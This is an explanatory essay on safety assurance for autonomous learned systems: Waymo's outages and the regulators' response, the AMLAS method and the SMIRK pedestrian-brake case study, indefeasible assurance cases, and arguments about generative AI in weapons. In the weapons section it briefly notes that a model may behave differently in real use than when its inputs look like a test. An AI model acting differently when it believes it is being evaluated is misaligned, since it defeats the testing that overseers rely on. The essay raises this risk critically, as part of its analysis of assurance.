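Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* covers a hearing where city officials said their dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer in at least one case. Nobody outside the company can work out a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings without knowing how many cars stalled.

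Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Cummings called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Both wanted additional permits to be required for fleets above a certain size. This is sensible because, even if each car is equally safe, a fleet of 2,500 can block a city, while 25 cars are too few to do so.

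### What changed after the power cut

Waymo dealt with the overload partly by having its cars request confirmation less often. It began sending them information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, so removing some of them requires evidence that the cars make safe decisions without them.

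California also adopted regulations in April 2026 that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allow local emergency officials to order the companies to clear an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

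Three days later, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers on board, though ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports no injuries. What Waymo learned from the power cut did not prevent this, perhaps because the traffic lights were working and the crowd caused the problem.

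In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The favourable crash statistics discussed earlier do not show that the cars are safe on freeways, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeway driving.

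A day after that report, the company handled a storm somewhat better. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance, and paused its Bay Area service as streets flooded, although one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). A supervisor's job includes deciding when not to drive. When there is no supervisor in the car, the company's operations staff have to make that decision, so the assurance case should cover them as well as the software.

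### The six stages of AMLAS

An assurance case divides a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on these roads", into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. For learned components, the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages and produces 34 documents and datasets. Borg and colleagues describe the stages:

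1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and in what environment.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into targets for performance and robustness that a model can pass or fail.
3. **Data.** They state what the data must contain, then assemble separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, record the reasons for their design choices, and check the model on the internal test data.
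5. **Verification.** They check it again on data that had no influence on training.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios, and show that the system can tolerate the errors they expect from it.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and together these arguments form the component's part of the assurance case. Developers can return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

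AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes that they are correct. Those requirements come from a hazard analysis, which may have relied on a driver. Developers who remove the driver therefore have to return to that analysis, which comes before stage 1, even if they do not change the network's weights.

### SMIRK, from hazard to test result

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to the pedestrian brake, which they call SMIRK. To keep its domain as simple as possible, they restricted it to a single-lane country road on a clear day with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one upright pedestrian. Besides setting the pedestrian detection targets described earlier, they limited false positives to 0.1 per cent of images.

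All the data came from a simulator. Eight human figures each went through 616 scenarios, in which they crossed the road or walked along it at various speeds, angles and distances. In another 100 scenarios, cones, cubes and other simple shapes crossed the road, to test whether the network would wrongly classify them as people. The developers put different figures in each dataset, so the businesswoman, child and male construction worker used in the final verification were new to the network. Engineers who had not helped build the model carried out the verification.

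SMIRK guards against unfamiliar images with an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress a picture and then rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar pictures well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the picture is unlike the training data. If the difference is large, SMIRK ignores the detected object for the rest of the encounter. The autoencoder was too unreliable at close range, so SMIRK applies it only to objects at least 10 metres away.

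These are the results on the verification data:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

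(The first row divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3 per cent.)

The network alone produced too many false positives. The guard solved that problem by rejecting every simple shape, but it rejected real people too. It removed 307 false positives but also discarded 2,762 correct detections, all of them within 50 metres of the car.

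Borg and colleagues conclude that the network with its guard meets every requirement, but the last row of the table gives reason to doubt this. Their written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences contain no more than one miss, so only 1 per cent may contain more. The observed figure is 2.3 per cent, which passes only because their results section uses a limit of 3 per cent.

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections, probably because the three figures in the training data wore casual or office clothes. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so he should be the pedestrian in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. The guard made the system ignore him in nearly 9 per cent of these, above the 7 per cent limit, and people in work clothes are among the most likely to be standing in a road. The developers checked the limits separately only for the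 child, whom they considered the hardest case, and the results for the child were well within them.

The developers also tested the whole brake in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. The car started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from only 20 metres away and it barely had time to slow down. The car never braked for a simple shape. These results are encouraging, but even if the testers had drawn the encounters at random, 25 successes would show only that the brake fails to respond in fewer than 11 per cent of encounters. Only four of the 25 involved the construction worker.

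### What SMIRK's developers do not claim

Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow domain, but they state that SMIRK "shall never be used in a real vehicle" and have not analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. The simulated road contains only scripted objects, so the network has seen very few of the objects it might mistake for a person. All the simulated pedestrians reflect radar in the same way, unlike real people. They had also found in earlier work that very similar test scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks or other driver-assistance systems that might act at the same time.

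SMIRK also depends on its driver as the fallback when the guard rejects an image. In a car without a driver, the construction worker would have no protection if the guard rejected the image. The developers could make the car brake for rejected objects, but it would then brake for cones and cubes, which the guard was meant to prevent. Slowing gently might be a reasonable compromise, but the developers would need new tests to show that.

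### Could new information overturn the case?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as justifying a claim so well that believing it is rational and later experience is highly likely to confirm it. Under Assurance 2.0, their method for writing assurance cases, a case should be indefeasible. This means that the assessors have searched for objections, called defeaters, thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible new information would change their judgement.

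Some claims about learned components can meet this standard. If engineers have compared a collision-avoidance network with its lookup table at every entry and stored the exceptions, only a mistake in the comparison, not new flight data, could overturn the claim that the combined system matches the table. The claim that the table's advice is safe is separate, and one surprising encounter could overturn it.

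SMIRK's requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance is much easier to defeat. A single new figure in unusual clothes could defeat it, and the construction worker already nearly does. Adding work clothes to the training data would remove this defeater but not others, such as a person in a carnival costume.

A statistical claim is harder to refute than an absolute one. "The car misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100,000 under conditions like those of the tests" allows for some failures, so one missed pedestrian does not refute it. But evidence that the conditions have changed would make the claim irrelevant, and nobody can list every change that matters. Developers could narrow the claim further, for example to particular streets in dry weather, until no likely discovery would overturn it, but it might then cover too little to justify removing the driver.

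Indefeasibility applies to the overall judgement, not to every detail, so a safety case can meet the standard even though no one can rule out surprises on an open road. A car may meet an obstacle that its developers never imagined without invalidating the case, provided the case already allowed for some unforeseen obstacles and showed that the car usually responds safely to them. This requires evidence about how often surprises occur and how they end, which is hard but not impossible to collect.

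Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to base the safety case on guards rather than on the network. They accept that developers of a new technology can learn from its failures where some failures are tolerable, but they reject this approach where the harm is irreversible or too serious for society to risk. A stalled driverless taxi can reasonably be considered a tolerable failure, unless it blocks an ambulance.

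### What regulators ask for

In California, companies must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. At each stage, they must drive at least 50,000 miles with light vehicles or 500,000 with heavy ones and submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and readiness to operate, as Transport Topics reports in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

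Fifty thousand miles is too short a distance to show that a car is safe. At the human rate used in Waymo's comparison, drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance. A fleet with five times that rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an injury crash. The test miles can expose a badly flawed car, but the evidence that a good car is safe has to come from the safety case. Waymo was already carrying passengers in California when the state adopted these rules.

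The state can also withdraw permission. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit after the 2023 accident described earlier, and General Motors eventually closed the business. Withdrawal limits the harm from a flaw that nobody found beforehand, but it usually happens only after an incident.

The National Academies committee notes that the US aviation regulator usually takes part early in a system's development, while the road safety regulator tends to get involved near the end. The committee wants a general shift from investigating after accidents to requiring manufacturers to demonstrate safety before a system is widely used. It also proposes review boards like those that oversee research on human subjects.

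In medicine, most learned systems advise a clinician who remains responsible for the patient. One of the first exceptions was IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. Before the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018, the manufacturer tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care clinics. The system correctly identified about 87 per cent of patients with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it.

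A 13 per cent miss rate would be unacceptable in a braking system that detects pedestrians, but it is less dangerous in screening for diabetic eye disease. The disease usually develops slowly, and patients with a negative result are advised to have another test within a year, which gives the system a second chance to detect it. The photographs also come from a known type of camera and show one kind of object. These conditions make unsupervised use easier without requiring a better network.

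### General-purpose language models as components

A general-purpose language model might seem a natural replacement for the supervisor, because it can interpret situations that no rule covers. Cummings opposes this for weapons. In a 2025 paper that Carchidi summarises, Cummings argues that generative AI should have no influence on the control, activation, supervision, direction or governance of any weapon system. The argument has three main parts:

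- The models' outputs are too often wrong, and the same input can produce different outputs.
- The models lack the higher reasoning that very uncertain situations require.
- Their developers skipped the middle of the usual path from research to use, in which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions and learn from its early failures. Drones went through 30 years of military research and development, and generative AI went through none.

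All three arguments have reasonable replies. Developers can freeze a model and make it always choose its highest-scoring output, which removes most of the variation between runs, although a slight change in wording may still change the answer. Current models can explain what a half-hidden sign means or why a reversing lorry needs room, which Cummings in 2021 expected to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. The missing tests should be carried out, but their absence doesn't necessarily justify a permanent ban. People also misidentify targets, so a ban could lead to more deaths if a model made fewer mistakes than they do.

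The last reply depends on showing that the model makes fewer mistakes in combat, which would be extremely difficult. There is very little representative test data, opponents try to deceive the system, and a model may behave differently in real use than it does when its inputs look like a test. A conventional software guard can keep a weapon from firing outside a permitted area, but it cannot tell whether a person inside that area is a soldier or a farmer. Cummings's argument is therefore strong when the model chooses targets, but weaker when conventional software can check the model's output, as in scheduling a drone's maintenance.

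Human approval adds protection only if the person has an independent view of the situation and enough time to use it. If a model summarises the sensor data and leaves out a school, an officer who sees only the summary has no way to notice the omission before approving a strike.

The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi at a dark junction. A language model could answer the car's questions without making it wait in a queue, but every car would then share the model's mistakes. Engineers could restrict the model to suggesting actions that a simpler system checks, such as crossing at walking pace with the emergency brake active. The National Academies committee warns that existing compliance processes, which regulators consider adequate for some learned components, may not be adequate for generative ones.

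### A checklist for assessors

An assessor deciding whether a learned component can work without supervision should ask for at least the following:

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What did the supervisor do, and what does it now? | A log of every intervention, with a replay of what the system would have done alone |
| Which safety claims relied on a person? | A new hazard analysis that gives no credit for a driver or operator |
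| Where may the system work, and what happens at the boundary? | A list of conditions with ranges, and tests of the fallback when each one is exceeded |
| Do the data cover those conditions? | Coverage figures, a list of the gaps, and an independent source for how often conditions occur |
| Does the component meet its limits for everyone? | Separate results for each group of people and each condition, measured against the limits as originally written |
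| What does the guard cost? | Results with the guard on and off, and a count of the correct outputs it rejects |
| Are there enough tests? | The number of independent encounters, every failure, and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate |
| Can remote staff cope? | A drill in which the whole fleet asks for help at once, with response times and a safe outcome for cars that get no answer |
| What could overturn the case? | A record of the objections that independent reviewers raised, and how the developers answered each one |
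| What happens after an update or a surprise? | Rules for repeating tests, monitoring in operation, and written conditions for stopping the service |
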